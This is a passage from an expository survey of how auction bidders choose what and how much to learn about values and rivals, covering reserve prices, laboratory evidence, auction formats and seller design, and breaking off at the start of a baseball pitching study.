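| λ = 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.641 | 0.359 | 0.108 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.719 | 0.281 | 0.181 |
| Values known | 0 or 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

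When information is easier to acquire, the item is more likely to go to someone who values it. But with two bidders, revenue also falls, because the bids are further apart and the seller receives the lower one.

The effect on revenue depends on the number of bidders. If everyone knows their value, the price is 1 when at least two bidders have a high value and 0 otherwise. The average price is 0.25 with two bidders, 0.5 with three and 0.69 with four. If nobody can learn, the price is 0.5 however many bidders there are. A seller with four bidders therefore does better if they all know their values than if none do.

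### What a reserve price does to learning

A reserve price is the lowest bid the seller will accept. In the example with λ = 0.25, a reserve below 0.119 has no effect because nobody bids that low. A higher reserve changes both what bidders learn and who can buy.

A bidder doesn't bid at any posterior below the reserve, so the bidder merges all of these posteriors into one. Above the reserve, F again equals a constant plus λ ln[p/(1 − p)], but the constant is no longer 1/2. With a reserve of 0.5, each bidder has a posterior of 0.24 about 59% of the time and stays out. Otherwise the posterior is between 0.76 and 0.94. Nobody bids just above the reserve, because the small profit from winning there doesn't justify the effort of distinguishing that case from the others.

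| Reserve price | Chance of sale | Value to winner, or 0 if unsold | Seller's revenue | Each bidder's spending on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.119 | 100% | 0.641 | 0.359 | 0.032 |
| 0.45 | 70% | 0.601 | 0.390 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 0.578 | 0.387 | 0.055 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.508 | 0.364 | 0.049 |

A reserve near the average value makes learning most useful, because an uninformed bidder is then close to indifferent between buying and staying out. Shi's *Optimal Auctions with Information Acquisition* (2007) likewise finds that the incentive to learn grows as the reserve approaches the average value from either side. In this example, the extra learning doesn't make the auction more efficient, because the item goes unsold about a third of the time at a reserve of 0.5, and the lost sales outweigh the benefit of better-informed bidders.

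A seller who ignored how the reserve changes what bidders learn would set it too high. If bidders kept the posteriors they had without a reserve, the best reserve would be 0.5 and revenue would be 0.413. Once bidders adjust their learning, a reserve of 0.5 yields revenue of only 0.387. The best reserve is then about 0.44, though it raises revenue by only 0.003 compared with a reserve of 0.5.

Shi finds that, under certain conditions, the best reserve lies between the average value and the standard reserve, which takes the bidders' information as given. Here the average value is 0.5, and so is the standard reserve if it is calculated from bidders' posteriors without a reserve. The best reserve is 0.44, slightly below both, so a seller can't rely on Shi's rule when bidders learn flexibly.

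### When the prior matters

Every number in these tables would stay the same if the entropy cost were replaced with its fixed-reference version, using an even reference prior. As with a person choosing alone, we can't tell the two costs apart from behaviour under a single known prior. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) makes the broader point that the same outcome in a game can arise under several cost functions.

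The two costs give different predictions when the odds change. Suppose the item is now worth 1 to each bidder with probability 0.9, both bidders know this, and λ is still 0.25.

| Chance of a high value is 0.9 | Entropy cost | Fixed-reference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Range of bids | 0.66 to 0.99 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The entropy cost of a test is lower when bidders are nearly sure of a high value, so they learn more and their bids spread out further. This lowers the seller's revenue because there are only two bidders.

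Locally invariant posteriors are not a suitable test here, because a change in the prior odds also changes the rival's bids, which moves the range of posteriors even under the entropy cost. But if a bid of p is converted to odds of p/(1 − p), the odds at the highest bid under the entropy cost are e^(1/λ) times the odds at the lowest, whatever the prior. With λ = 0.25, this ratio is about 55. Under the fixed-reference cost, it falls from 55 at even prior odds to about 4 when the chance of a high value is 0.9. An experimenter who varied the prior odds and could observe bids precisely could tell the two costs apart.

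Bidders in the same auction can also have different priors. Ozbek assumes that each bidder privately knows their prior and a personal cost multiplier, and that an experiment costs the multiplier times a base cost that doesn't depend on the prior. The same due diligence would then cost a confident bidder and a doubtful one the same amount if they had the same multiplier. Under an entropy cost, it would cost the confident bidder less, and a seller who saw one bidder study more than another would have to work out whether that bidder had a different prior or a lower cost of learning.

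### How much people pay to learn their value

Gretschko and Rajko (2015), in *Excess information acquisition in auctions*, ran the first laboratory test of a standard model in which bidders can buy information about their own value. Gretschko describes the design and results in detail in an earlier version of the paper. Each of 120 subjects in Cologne played 20 auctions against three computer bidders. All values were drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 points. The computers bid their exact values. The subject knew only the distribution, but could pay a fixed fee to learn their own exact value. The fee was 2 points for half of the subjects and 8 for the others.

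Subjects could buy only complete information, so the experiment doesn't test flexible learning. In a second-price auction, an informed subject earns 5 points on average before paying the fee, while an uninformed one who bids 50 earns about 1.6. The prediction is therefore that subjects will buy the information if the fee is less than about 3.4 points.

Half of the subjects played second-price auctions, and the other half played English auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. With a fee of 8, nobody should have bought information in either format, but subjects bought it in 59% of the auctions in one format and 51% in the other. They covered any losses with their own money, and Gretschko found no sign that they bought less in later rounds. With a fee of 2, subjects in the second-price auction should always have bought information, but they bought slightly too little.

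Subjects who stayed uninformed bid too low. When the fee was 8, their average bid in the second-price auction was 40.6, while the best bid was 50. Even among subjects who bought information, only a little over half of the bids in the second-price auctions were within a point of the subject's value.

Revenue and efficiency were lower when information costs were higher, as the theory predicts for this design. With three informed rivals in a second-price auction, the average price should be 60 if the subject learns their value and about 57.8 if they bid 50 without learning it. In the two-bidder example, higher information costs raised revenue. This difference fits the earlier point that learning helps the seller when there are enough bidders.

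Gretschko and Rajko explain the excess learning by regret. Someone who bids without knowing their value may win and then discover that they paid too much. In Gretschko's version of the model, each point overpaid feels like a loss of 1 + α points. The best uninformed bid is then

100 × (√(1 + α) − 1)/α

Gretschko estimates α at 1.25, which gives a bid of 40, close to the observed average. Subjects who lost without buying information never found out their value, so the model leaves out regret over missed bargains. Risk aversion could also explain the low bids, but it would make subjects less willing to buy information, because buying makes their earnings more variable.

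Regret about overpaying explains the low bids well, but it can't explain why anyone would pay 8 points for information. With α = 1.25, an uninformed subject who bids 40 still gets an average benefit of about 0.9 points after allowing for regret, and so would pay at most about 4.1 points for information that brings in 5. Even someone with an extreme dislike of overpaying could avoid both regret and loss by bidding 0 without information, whereas buying it for 8 points loses 3 on average. Some subjects must have overestimated the benefit of the information, as Gretschko also suggests, or valued knowing for its own sake.

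Purchases in the English auctions support the idea that subjects misjudged the benefit. Subjects could wait at no cost until only one rival was left, and by then the price would often be too high for information to be worth buying. With a fee of 2, it made no sense to buy information before the auction price reached 20. Subjects bought it when the auction price was 2 on average, within seconds of the start, and 97% of purchases came while at least two rivals were still bidding. Gretschko also cites an experiment by Davis, Katok and Kwasnica in which bidders had to pay for information before they could take part, and again spent too much on it.

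Freeman, Kimbrough and Reiss (2017) had subjects bid in an auction for an item that was also available at a posted price. Subjects had to give up other earnings to look up that price. When they had to give up more, they looked it up less often and overbid more, as the model predicted.

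## Auctions in which bidders choose which facts to study

Two companies bidding for an oil field would extract the same oil, but each has its own drilling costs. Before bidding, a company can study the amount of oil, its own costs or its rival. In the private-value auctions above, bidders only decided how much to learn about their own value. When they can also choose what to study, that choice depends on the auction format.

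### Why precision is worth more in a first-price auction

With independent private values, bidders who learn secretly have the same incentive to learn in first-price and second-price auctions. But Persico (2000), in *Information Acquisition in Auctions*, showed that when the bidders' information is related, they acquire more of it in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction.

Suppose two companies are bidding for an oil field, and one company's geologist reports that it holds a lot of oil. The rival's geologist has probably found the same, so the company can also expect the rival to bid high. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so predicting the rival's bid helps a company avoid paying far more than it needs to. In a second-price auction the winner pays the rival's bid whether or not it predicted that bid, so the prediction is worth less.

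Kim and Koh (2017), in *Learning Rival’s Information in Interdependent Value Auctions*, solve a small model of this kind. (This is a different Kim from the co-author of *Auctions with flexible information acquisition*.) Each of two bidders has a signal that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the signals match 70% of the time, and the item is worth 0.6 times a bidder's own signal plus 0.4 times the rival's. Neither bidder knows their signal at first, but each can pay 0.05 to learn it. Kim and Koh's formulas then give these results:

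| | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bidder learns their signal | 74% | 81% |
| Each bidder's gain after learning costs | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.322 | 0.303 |

The first-price auction earns less because of its pricing rule, not because its bidders learn more. If they also learned only 74% of the time, revenue would be even lower, at 0.299. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a high signal pays more when the rival's signal is also high, which leaves the bidder less profit from private information. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber showed in 1982 that this effect favours the second-price auction when bidders' information is fixed.

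Persico's bidders choose how accurate a signal to buy, and Kim and Koh's bidders choose whether to buy one given signal, so neither model has flexible learning.

### The common part or the private part

Bobkova (2024), in *Information Choice in Auctions*, asks which facts bidders study when they can't study everything. The item's value to a bidder is the sum of a common part, such as the amount of oil in a field, and a private part, such as the advantage of a company's own drilling equipment. Every bidder would gain equally from the oil, so the efficient outcome is for the field to go to the company with the highest private part.

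Suppose the common part S and the two private parts are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A bidder can learn either S or their own private part T exactly and for free, but not both. If both bidders in a second-price auction study S, each bids S + 1/2, which is what the item is worth to them on average. The winner pays that same amount, so neither bidder makes a profit on average.

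Now suppose one bidder studies T instead and bids T + 1/2. This bidder wins when T is above S, which is still half the time. When they win, T averages 2/3 and S averages 1/3, compared with 1/2 each before, so the item is still worth 1 to them on average. But the average price falls from 1 to 5/6, because they win when the rival has seen a low S.

The bidder can do better still by bidding high enough to be sure of winning when T is above 1/2 and staying out otherwise. The rival's bid already includes S, so a bidder who wins pays for the common part in full and gains T − 1/2, whatever S is. This strategy earns 1/8 on average, while studying S earned nothing.

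If both bidders study their private parts, each earns 1/6 and neither can gain by switching to S. The item then goes to the bidder who values it more, but the seller's revenue is only 5/6, compared with 1 when both bidders study S.

The working version of Bobkova (2021) extends the argument to noisy signals. With two bidders, in every symmetric equilibrium of the second-price auction, both study only the private part of their value, provided the two signals are equally informative about the total value, meaning that a buyer facing a posted price would be equally happy with either. The result also holds if the private signal is more accurate than this condition requires. It fails if the common part costs less to study at every level of accuracy, because a bidder whose rival studies only the private part would then switch to the common part.

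With more than two bidders, it is still an equilibrium for each bidder to study the private part of their own value, but Bobkova rules out other equilibria only in special cases. Even with two bidders, asymmetric equilibria can be inefficient. In the online appendix to the published article, Bobkova (2024) constructs one in which one bidder studies the common part and the other studies their private part. Nobody then knows the first bidder's private part, so the item may go to the bidder who values it less.

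### How the first-price auction differs

In the same example, suppose each bidder in a first-price auction studies their own private part. Each bids (1 + T)/2 and earns 1/6, as in the second-price auction. But a bidder who studied the rival's private part instead would know the rival's bid and could offer slightly more. They would always win an item worth 1 on average, pay about 3/4 and earn about 1/4. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both bidders to study their own private part. In a second-price auction, learning the rival's private part would not change anyone's best bid.

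Even if bidders can't study each other, the first-price auction may have an equilibrium in which both study the common part, although the private part is no harder to study. When the common part is easier to study at every level of accuracy, bidders study it in both formats and, by Persico's result, at least as closely in the first-price auction. Any extra effort there is wasted, because the common part doesn't affect who should get the item.

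But the first-price auction's reward for precision can also help efficiency. In an example from the online appendix, a bidder can get a noisy signal of the common part or pay 0.5 more to learn the total value exactly. The second-price auction has an equilibrium in which both bidders choose the noisy signal, because learning the total value would gain a bidder only 0.499. In the first-price auction, the gain is at least 0.520, so this is no longer an equilibrium. The first-price auction instead has an equilibrium, absent from the second-price auction, in which both bidders learn their total values, including their private parts. The margins are small, but the example shows that the second-price auction's advantage depends on which signals are available.

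The published article also considers bidders who can shift their attention gradually between the private and common parts. They learn more about the private part and less about the common part in the second-price auction than in the first-price auction. In all these versions bidders choose from a given menu of signals, so the results do not cover flexible learning.

### Paying to learn what a rival knows

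Kim and Koh open their paper with the Korean mobile operator KT, which in 2013 set up a task force to estimate what blocks of radio spectrum were worth to its rivals as well as to itself. In their main model, each bidder knows its own signal from the start and can pay to learn its rival's.

In the second-price auction, nobody pays to learn the rival's signal, because knowing it would not change their bid. A bidder with a signal of 1 bids 1 and a bidder with a signal of 0 bids 0. Suppose again that a bidder's own signal has a weight of 0.6. If the rival's signal is low, a bidder with a high signal pays nothing for an item worth 0.6. If the rival's signal is high, that bidder pays 1 for an item worth 1. A bidder with a low signal would have to pay 1 to win an item worth 0.4 against a rival with a high signal.

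In the first-price auction, a bidder with a high signal could bid much less if they knew their rival's signal was low. The table shows what Kim and Koh's formulas imply when the signals match 70% of the time.

| Cost of learning rival's signal | High-signal bidders who learn it | Low-signal bidders who learn it | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 or more | 0% | 0% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
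| 0.07 | 84% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.03 | 93% | 45% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Near 0 | almost 100% | 67% | 0.47 | 0.35 |

When learning costs 0.07, mostly high-signal bidders learn, and they use the information to bid less against weak rivals. As the cost falls, more low-signal bidders find out when the rival's signal is high, and they bid more because the item is then worth more than their own signal suggested. High-signal bidders can no longer count on a low rival bid, and revenue rises above that of the second-price auction.

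### Checking the strongest rival first

Studying rivals can benefit a bidder even in a second-price auction with private values, if bidders also have to pay to learn their own value. In *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (Pernoud and Gleyze, 2024), each bidder can first learn about the strongest rival's value and then decide how much to learn about their own.

Suppose there are two bidders, each with 16 equally likely values. Under the entropy cost, learning one's own value takes four yes-or-no questions. A bidder can instead ask first whether the rival's value is in the upper half, and then whether their own is. Half the time the answers differ, and the bidder can stop because they already know whether they will win. Otherwise they ask three more questions to learn their exact value. This takes 1 + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 3.5 questions on average. In this example, checking the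 rival saves effort whenever there are more than eight possible values.

The bidder has to check the rival's value first because knowing it helps only in deciding how much to learn about the bidder's own value. A bidder who already knows their own value should bid it, whatever the rival's value is.

Lowering the cost of information does not lead every bidder to learn their exact value. As λ approaches zero, a bidder avoids almost every mistake under either plan, but the plan with 3.5 questions is still cheaper than the one with four. If every bidder learned and bid their exact value, any one of them could save by checking the strongest rival first, so full learning can't be an equilibrium, however small λ is. If bidders could learn only about their own values, they would all learn them exactly once λ was small enough.

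In Bobkova's model of a second-price auction, bidders gain nothing from studying a rival. Each bidder picks only one signal, so learning about the rival can't save them the cost of a later signal about themselves.

### Why the seller loses

The highest-value bidder still wins when λ is small, but the price can be lower. With three bidders, values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an entropy cost, Pernoud and Gleyze calculate that a bidder first finds out which of four ranges contains the strongest rival's value: below 0.28, 0.28 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.72, or above 0.72. Suppose the winner's value is 0.9 and both losers' values are below 0.72. Each loser learns only that their own value is below 0.72 and bids the average for that range, 0.36, which becomes the price. If the losers had known their exact values and bid them, the price would have been the higher of the two, which averages 0.48.

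Averaged over all cases, these ranges imply revenue of about 0.43, compared with 0.50 when all bidders know their own values. The difference goes to the bidders. With only two bidders, the seller loses no revenue on average, because there is only one losing bid and its average is the same either way.

This result depends on what losers bid. Someone who knows they will lose has no reason to prefer bidding 0.36 to bidding 0.3 or 0.4. Pernoud and Gleyze assume that bidders occasionally bid at random by mistake, so a likely loser has a small chance of winning and does best by bidding their expected value. Without an assumption like this, other losing bids would also be consistent with equilibrium, and the price could be different.

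In the main model, bidders can divide the possible values into any ranges they like, but they can't buy noisy signals. Pernoud and Gleyze also study fully flexible learning in a simpler setting, where bidders start out knowing whether their own value is high or low and can learn only whether any rival's value is high. Again, bidders don't fully learn their exact values, and revenue is lower.

A more restrictive assumption is that a bidder can learn about the strongest rival without studying each one. If bidders have to study all their rivals at once and pay for each, the cost rises with the number of rivals. In one of Pernoud and Gleyze's examples, studying rivals stops being worthwhile at about eight bidders, and the revenue loss disappears. If bidders can study rivals one at a time and stop when they find a strong one, it remains worthwhile in larger auctions.

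### The Los Angeles licence

In 1994 and 1995, the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned mobile phone licences. The Los Angeles licence sold for $26 per resident, while the Chicago licence, which Pernoud and Gleyze describe as less profitable, sold for $31. In an earlier version of their paper, Pernoud and Gleyze (2023) report the argument that Pacific Telesis, which already operated in California, had scared off its competitors. The other bidders had learned that it intended to bid and presumed it would win.

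Another bidder, GTE, prepared in a way that fits the model well. Its team checked which companies were eligible to bid for each licence, estimated their budgets and worked out which licences would suit their existing networks. The team seems to have thought it had little chance in Los Angeles, so it concentrated on other licences.

The low price is weaker evidence than GTE's preparations. Even rivals who knew exactly what the licence was worth to them might have stayed away if they expected to lose. They might also have feared that Pacific Telesis knew the market better and would let them win only if they overpaid. That fear cannot arise in a model with independent private values. The auction was also ascending, and bidders could watch each other's bids.

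The cost of preparing a bid makes the effect stronger. Pernoud and Gleyze find that when λ is small, two bidders with different values will almost never both pay this cost, because the weaker one learns that they would lose. In the UK's 1991 auction of television franchises, applicants had to submit detailed programme plans. In the Midlands and Scotland, the existing broadcaster was expected to win and was the only bidder.

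### When rivals determine the prior

Under the entropy cost, checking the strongest rival takes less of a question when there are more bidders. With 16 possible values and ten bidders, the strongest of a bidder's nine rivals has a value in the lower half only once in 512 auctions, so checking which half it is in takes about 0.02 of a question. The whole plan then takes about 2.5 questions, compared with 3.5 when there are two bidders and four for learning one's own value directly. If the check took a full question whatever the prior, the plan would still take 3.5 questions with ten bidders. Checking therefore saves about 1.5 questions under the entropy cost and half a question under the fixed cost.

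In this example the prior comes from nature, because bidders study each other's values. The two families of cost can differ more sharply when bidders study a rival's decision. A company with a high value has reason to tell its rivals, since they may then give up studying the item. Suppose such announcements are always true and rivals stay away when they hear one. As in the ultimatum bargain, the entropy cost of checking something already certain is zero, so the rivals can check every announcement. The risk of being caught can then deter false announcements.

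If each check had a fixed price, nobody would pay to verify an announcement that was always true. A company with a low value could then bluff and win at a low price, so the announcements would not remain true.

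## Auction design when learning is costly

Sellers can rarely see what bidders have studied, but they can influence it through the rules of the sale, such as what the winner pays, whether there is a reserve price and when bids are due. The best rules depend on the aim. A planner wants the item to go to whoever values it most, without bidders studying it needlessly, while a seller wants revenue.

### When bidders learn the right amount

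In *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) let each person learn secretly before taking part. They prove that, when values are private, a planner can get both the right learning and the right allocation by charging each person for the harm their participation does to the others. Economists call this rule the VCG mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. With one item, it is a second-price auction, because the winner deprives the runner-up of the item.

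Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to Anna and, independently, to Ben. If neither knows their value, both bid 0.5, and the item is worth 0.5 on average to whoever gets it. If Anna learns her value, she wins when it is 1 and Ben gets the item otherwise, so its average value to the winner rises to 0.75, a gain of 0.25 for the planner. Half the time, Anna wins an item worth 1 and pays 0.5, so her own average gain is also 0.25. If Ben has already learned his value, neither Anna nor the planner gains if she also learns hers.

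Anna's price equals what Ben loses, so her own gain from learning equals the total gain. This holds whether or not her learning cost depends on her prior, because the same cost is subtracted from both gains.

However, the result guarantees that the best plan is an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that bidders will choose it. If learning costs 0.1, exactly one of them should learn, which gives a net surplus of 0.65. In one equilibrium only Anna learns, and in another only Ben does. In a third, each learns with probability 0.6, and the surplus averages 0.59 because sometimes both learn and sometimes neither does.

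With common values, Bergemann and Välimäki find that no mechanism can in general achieve both aims. *Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions* (Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki, 2008) shows what goes wrong when a bidder's value is their own signal plus α times the other bidders' signals. Let α be 0.5, let each signal be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose Ben hasn't learned his. If Anna's signal is 1, the item is worth 1.25 to her and 1 to Ben. Giving it to her instead of Ben adds only 0.25, or 0.125 on average across her two possible signals.

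In their version of the VCG mechanism, the winner pays what the item would be worth to them at the lowest signal that would still win. For Anna, that signal is 0.5 and the price is 0.75, so she gains 0.5 half the time, or 0.25 on average. This is twice the planner's gain, so if learning costs 0.2, she will learn when she shouldn't. Charging her 1, the item's value to Ben, would make the gains equal, but that price depends on her signal, so she would understate the signal.

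In general, the planner's gain is 1 − α times the bidder's. When α is positive, too many bidders learn, although the gap between the two gains shrinks as more bidders become informed. When α is negative, too few learn. If bidders can study the private and common parts of their value separately, they have the right incentive to study the private part but too strong an incentive to study the common part.

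### A reserve price that allows for learning

A reserve price can make bidders learn too much even with private values. Suppose a good costs nothing to produce and its only potential buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer should always get the good, so learning its value is a waste. But at a price of 0.5, the buyer would pay up to 0.125 to find out whether the good is worth less than the price. Shi proves that bidders in standard auctions learn too much whenever the reserve is positive and below a point somewhat above the average value.

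Shi finds that, with one buyer, a seller who accounts for learning never sets a higher price than one who treats the buyer's information as fixed. The seller may lower the price to prevent learning or to encourage it. To see both cases, suppose the buyer can pay 0.05 to learn their exact value.

If the good costs nothing to produce, the seller earns more by charging 0.316 than by charging 0.5. At 0.316, learning the good's value is worth only the fee, so the buyer is willing to buy without learning and the seller always sells. An uninformed buyer would accept 0.5, but at that price the buyer would pay to learn and then buy only half the time, which would give the seller 0.25 on average.

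If the good costs 0.5 to produce, the seller can profit only from a buyer who learns that the good is worth more than average. The seller's best price for an informed buyer is 0.75, but at that price learning isn't worth the fee. The seller has to cut the price to 0.684 to make the buyer willing to learn.

When there are many bidders, Shi's rule of moving the reserve towards the average value can mean raising it instead of lowering it, because better-informed bidders then tend to raise revenue. Shi points out that economists who use bids to judge whether sellers set good reserves usually ignore how the reserve affects learning. But Shi's bidders choose only how precise a signal to buy, at a cost that depends on its precision. The rule did not hold in the two-bidder auction with flexible learning.

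### Waiting for rivals to leave

In a sealed-bid auction, bidders decide what to learn before they know how strong the competition is. Compte and Jehiel (2005), in *Auctions and Information Acquisition*, compare this format with an ascending auction in which everyone can see how many bidders remain. In their model, some bidders know their values from the start, and the others can learn theirs at any time for a fixed cost.

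In one example, values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, learning costs 0.025 and five bidders are already informed. In a sealed second-price auction, learning their value would earn an uninformed bidder only 0.024 on average, so they bid 0.5 without learning it. In an ascending auction, they can wait before deciding whether to learn. If only one informed rival is left when the price reaches 0.5, that rival's value is between 0.5 and 1. Learning then earns 0.042 on average, more than it costs.

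Waiting is free, so uninformed bidders stay in until the price is about 0.55, in case all but one of their rivals leave. Their staying in can raise the price even if they never learn. Compte and Jehiel put the increase in revenue at 2.8% or more when there are many uninformed bidders as well as informed ones, although their formula gives about 1.6% with five informed bidders. They prove that the ascending auction earns more than the sealed-bid auction when there are enough bidders.

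This argument requires bidders to see their rivals leave. If they see only the price, a rising price can only be bad news, because it rules out weak competition. So bidders who didn't find learning worthwhile at the start never will.

Rezende (2017), in *Mid-auction information acquisition*, finds another reason to wait, which applies even when exits are hidden: a bidder who wins early never has to pay for information. A bidder who plans to learn should wait until the price p at which

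∫₀ᵖ F(v) dv = c

where F(v) is the chance that their value is below v and c is the cost of learning. The left side is the expected loss from buying something worth less than p. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a cost of 0.02, the bidder should wait until the price is 0.2. (The same formula gives the price of 20 before which subjects in the Cologne English auctions had no reason to buy information for 2 points.) The rivals' strategies don't affect this price. A short delay matters only if the auction ends during it, and the bidder then saves c but may have overpaid.

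Rezende proves that the ascending auction earns more than a sealed second-price auction when there are enough bidders with the same initial beliefs. It is also more efficient if the cost of learning is low enough that every bidder would eventually learn. In simulations with two to four bidders, the ascending auction raises revenue by 0.05% to 6.2% and efficiency by at most about 1%.

Compte and Jehiel object that Rezende's reason for waiting disappears if the winner has to do the work anyway, as when a buyer must plan how to combine two companies. Their own argument still holds in that case. They also note that some of Rezende's bidders have learning costs close to zero, and that without these bidders the ascending auction would be no better than the sealed one if exits were hidden.

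All these models use a fixed cost of learning, but an entropy cost wouldn't change during the auction either, because a rival's exit doesn't change a bidder's prior about their own private value.

### Inspecting with a guaranteed price

In *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) argue for descending auctions. They assume bidders must inspect the item before owning it, as a technology company would inspect a start-up. They cite press reports that put the cost of such inspections at 20–40% of the deal's size.

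In a sealed-bid or ascending auction, a bidder who inspects doesn't yet know what price will win. They may pay for the inspection, discover that the item is worth a great deal to them and still lose it. In a descending auction, they can inspect and then buy immediately at the current price. The highest price at which inspecting is worthwhile is the strike price σ, which satisfies

E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c

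If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and inspection costs 0.02, σ is 0.8. A bidder waits to inspect until the price is 0.8 or less, so if they then find that the item is worth more than 0.8 to them, they always get it.

To prove that the descending auction is efficient, Kleinberg and colleagues replace each bidder's value v with the smaller of v and σ. After inspection costs, a bidder who receives the item adds at most this amount to total welfare on average. They add exactly this amount if they always take the item when they inspect and find that v is above σ. The auction works as if there were no inspection costs and these smaller amounts were the bidders' values. With identical bidders, it therefore achieves as much welfare as a planner could.

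The difference can be large when valuable matches are rare. Suppose there are 500 bidders, each with a 1% chance that the item is worth 100 to them and a 99% chance that it is worth nothing, and each inspection costs 0.5. If they inspect one at a time and stop at the first success, the net gain averages about 50. If they must all decide at once whether to inspect, the best plan is for about 70 to inspect, and the net gain averages about 16.

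When bidders differ, the descending auction isn't fully efficient, because stronger bidders tend to wait for a lower price. In calibrations to start-up acquisitions and US timber auctions, Kleinberg and colleagues find that this usually lowers efficiency by less than one percentage point, while poor coordination of inspections typically lowers it by several points in the standard formats.

The cases for rising and falling prices are compatible. Compte and Jehiel, and also Rezende, show that an ascending auction can earn more than a sealed second-price auction when bidders may buy without inspecting. Kleinberg and colleagues focus mainly on efficiency and compare falling prices with both other formats when inspection is compulsory. A rising price lets some bidders avoid inspecting if the winner can buy without doing so. If every winner must inspect, only the losers' inspections are avoidable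 waste, and the guaranteed price in a falling-price auction does more to prevent them.

Both arguments assume that bidders can learn instantly, which is unrealistic when checks take weeks. Compte and Jehiel therefore suggest a two-round version. The seller takes sealed bids, keeps the two highest bidders and gives them time to investigate before they bid again. Uninformed bidders still bid above their expected value in the first round, because reaching the second gives them a chance to learn when only one rival is left.

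### Charging for the right to learn

A second-price auction with private values gives bidders the right incentives to learn, but it also leaves them much of the gain. Ozbek's 2025 design lets the seller recover some of this gain. Each bidder registers an experiment and pays a fee, then runs the experiment and bids in a second-price auction. The seller must know how bidders' average values and learning costs are distributed, but not any individual's unit cost of learning. In the main version, the seller must also be able to confirm that bidders ran the experiments they registered.

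Ozbek concludes that this design maximises both revenue and welfare. As in Anna's case, any change in what a bidder learns affects their payoff and total welfare equally, so the seller can let them choose their experiment. The fee may depend on a bidder's average value but not on their reported unit cost, because everyone would otherwise report whichever cost had the lowest fee.

The learning cost depends on the prior. In Ozbek's example, it grows with the distance between the bidder's initial and final estimates of the value. If it grows with the square of that distance and the two possible values are 1 apart, the test that is right 80% of the time costs 0.09 times the bidder's unit cost at an even prior and 0.015 times the unit cost at a prior of 0.9.

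In Ozbek's 2026 model, bidders' priors and unit costs are both private, and the base cost of an experiment does not depend on the bidder's prior. The seller must know how priors and unit costs are distributed, enforce the assigned experiments and prevent any other learning. Bidders must also commit to the second stage before they see their results. Under these conditions, Ozbek finds that maximising revenue can conflict with maximising welfare.

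A seller may want bidders to learn less than a planner would. Suppose an experiment by one bidder would add 0.3 to the value of the final allocation and would cost that bidder r, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A planner would want the bidder to run it whenever r is below 0.3. A seller who can't see r must offer enough to cover the highest cost at which the seller wants the experiment run. If that cutoff is t, the seller gains t(0.3 − t) on average, which is highest at t = 0.15. In Ozbek's general formula, the seller counts a unit cost of r as r + F(r)/f(r), where F and f are the distribution and density of unit costs. The 2025 design can't discourage learning in this way, because bidders with the same average value pay the same fee whichever experiment they choose.

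The other conflict concerns who gets the item. In the 2025 model, an "experiment" is a distribution of final estimates, so bidders who register the same experiment face the same distribution whatever they believed beforehand. In the 2026 model, "experiment" has its usual meaning, so an optimist and a pessimist reach different estimates from the same result. The seller therefore has to give bidders a reason to report their priors honestly. Ozbek's example with two possible priors shows that the most profitable way to do this can mean not always giving the item to the bidder with the highest estimate, even if the experiments are fixed.

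### Telling bidders something they can check

A seller can also influence learning by disclosing information. In 2022, Bergemann, Heumann, Morris, Sorokin and Winter showed that a seller in a second-price auction earns most by telling bidders their exact value if it is low and otherwise only that it is high. With three bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best cutoff is 0.25. Bidders above the cutoff all bid the expected value for that range, 0.625, so the winner pays 0.625 whenever at least two bidders are above it. Revenue averages 0.553, compared with 0.5 if the seller reveals everything.

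In Tian's model, bidders can check their value after the seller's disclosure, and more effort gives them a better chance of learning it exactly. If nobody else checks, a bidder in the high group would gain 0.088 from knowing their value exactly. With three bidders, evenly spread values and a cost that rises with the square of effort, Tian proves that the seller can earn more by dividing the high group more finely. The best policy overall remains unknown.

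The seller must know the distribution of values and the cost of checking, and must be able to inform each bidder privately about that bidder's own value. The second requirement is more plausible when the value depends on a painting's condition than when it depends on the buyer's taste.

In Tian's model, the cost of checking depends only on effort. Letting it also depend on bidders' prior beliefs could matter more here than in the other designs, because the seller's disclosure determines what bidders believe when they decide whether to check. Suppose there are eight equally likely values and the seller narrows them to four. A bidder then usually has less to gain from checking, but under the entropy cost, checking also becomes less costly, because finding the exact value takes two yes-or-no questions instead of three. Finer disclosure would therefore discourage checking less than it does in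 Tian's model.

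## Estimating attention costs from baseball, market entry and insurance

Most of these auction designs require the seller to know how costly learning is for bidders. In the laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs and the prior, so they can work out the cost from people's mistakes. Outside the laboratory, economists usually see only people's choices and have to infer payoffs, beliefs and costs from them. Baseball is unusual because economists can also measure the payoffs.

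### When to throw a fastball

In *Rational Inattention in the Infield*, Bhattacharya and Howard (2022) studied 6.9 million Major League Baseball pitches from 2008 to 2017. The pitcher throws either a fastball or another kind of pitch. The batter tries to prepare for the right one, and the pitcher wants him to guess wrong. How much each pitch helps also depends on the situation, such as the score and the number of strikes against the batter, who is out after three.

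If both players took full account of the situation, the pitcher would choose pitches at random, and a fastball would be exactly as good as the alternative in every situation. Otherwise the pitcher would throw only the better pitch. Bhattacharya and Howard tested this by comparing how each pitch changed the team's chance of winning, which they measured from the results of past games.

| Strikes | Share of fastballs | Wins gained per 1,000 fastballs, compared with other pitches |
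|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.51 |
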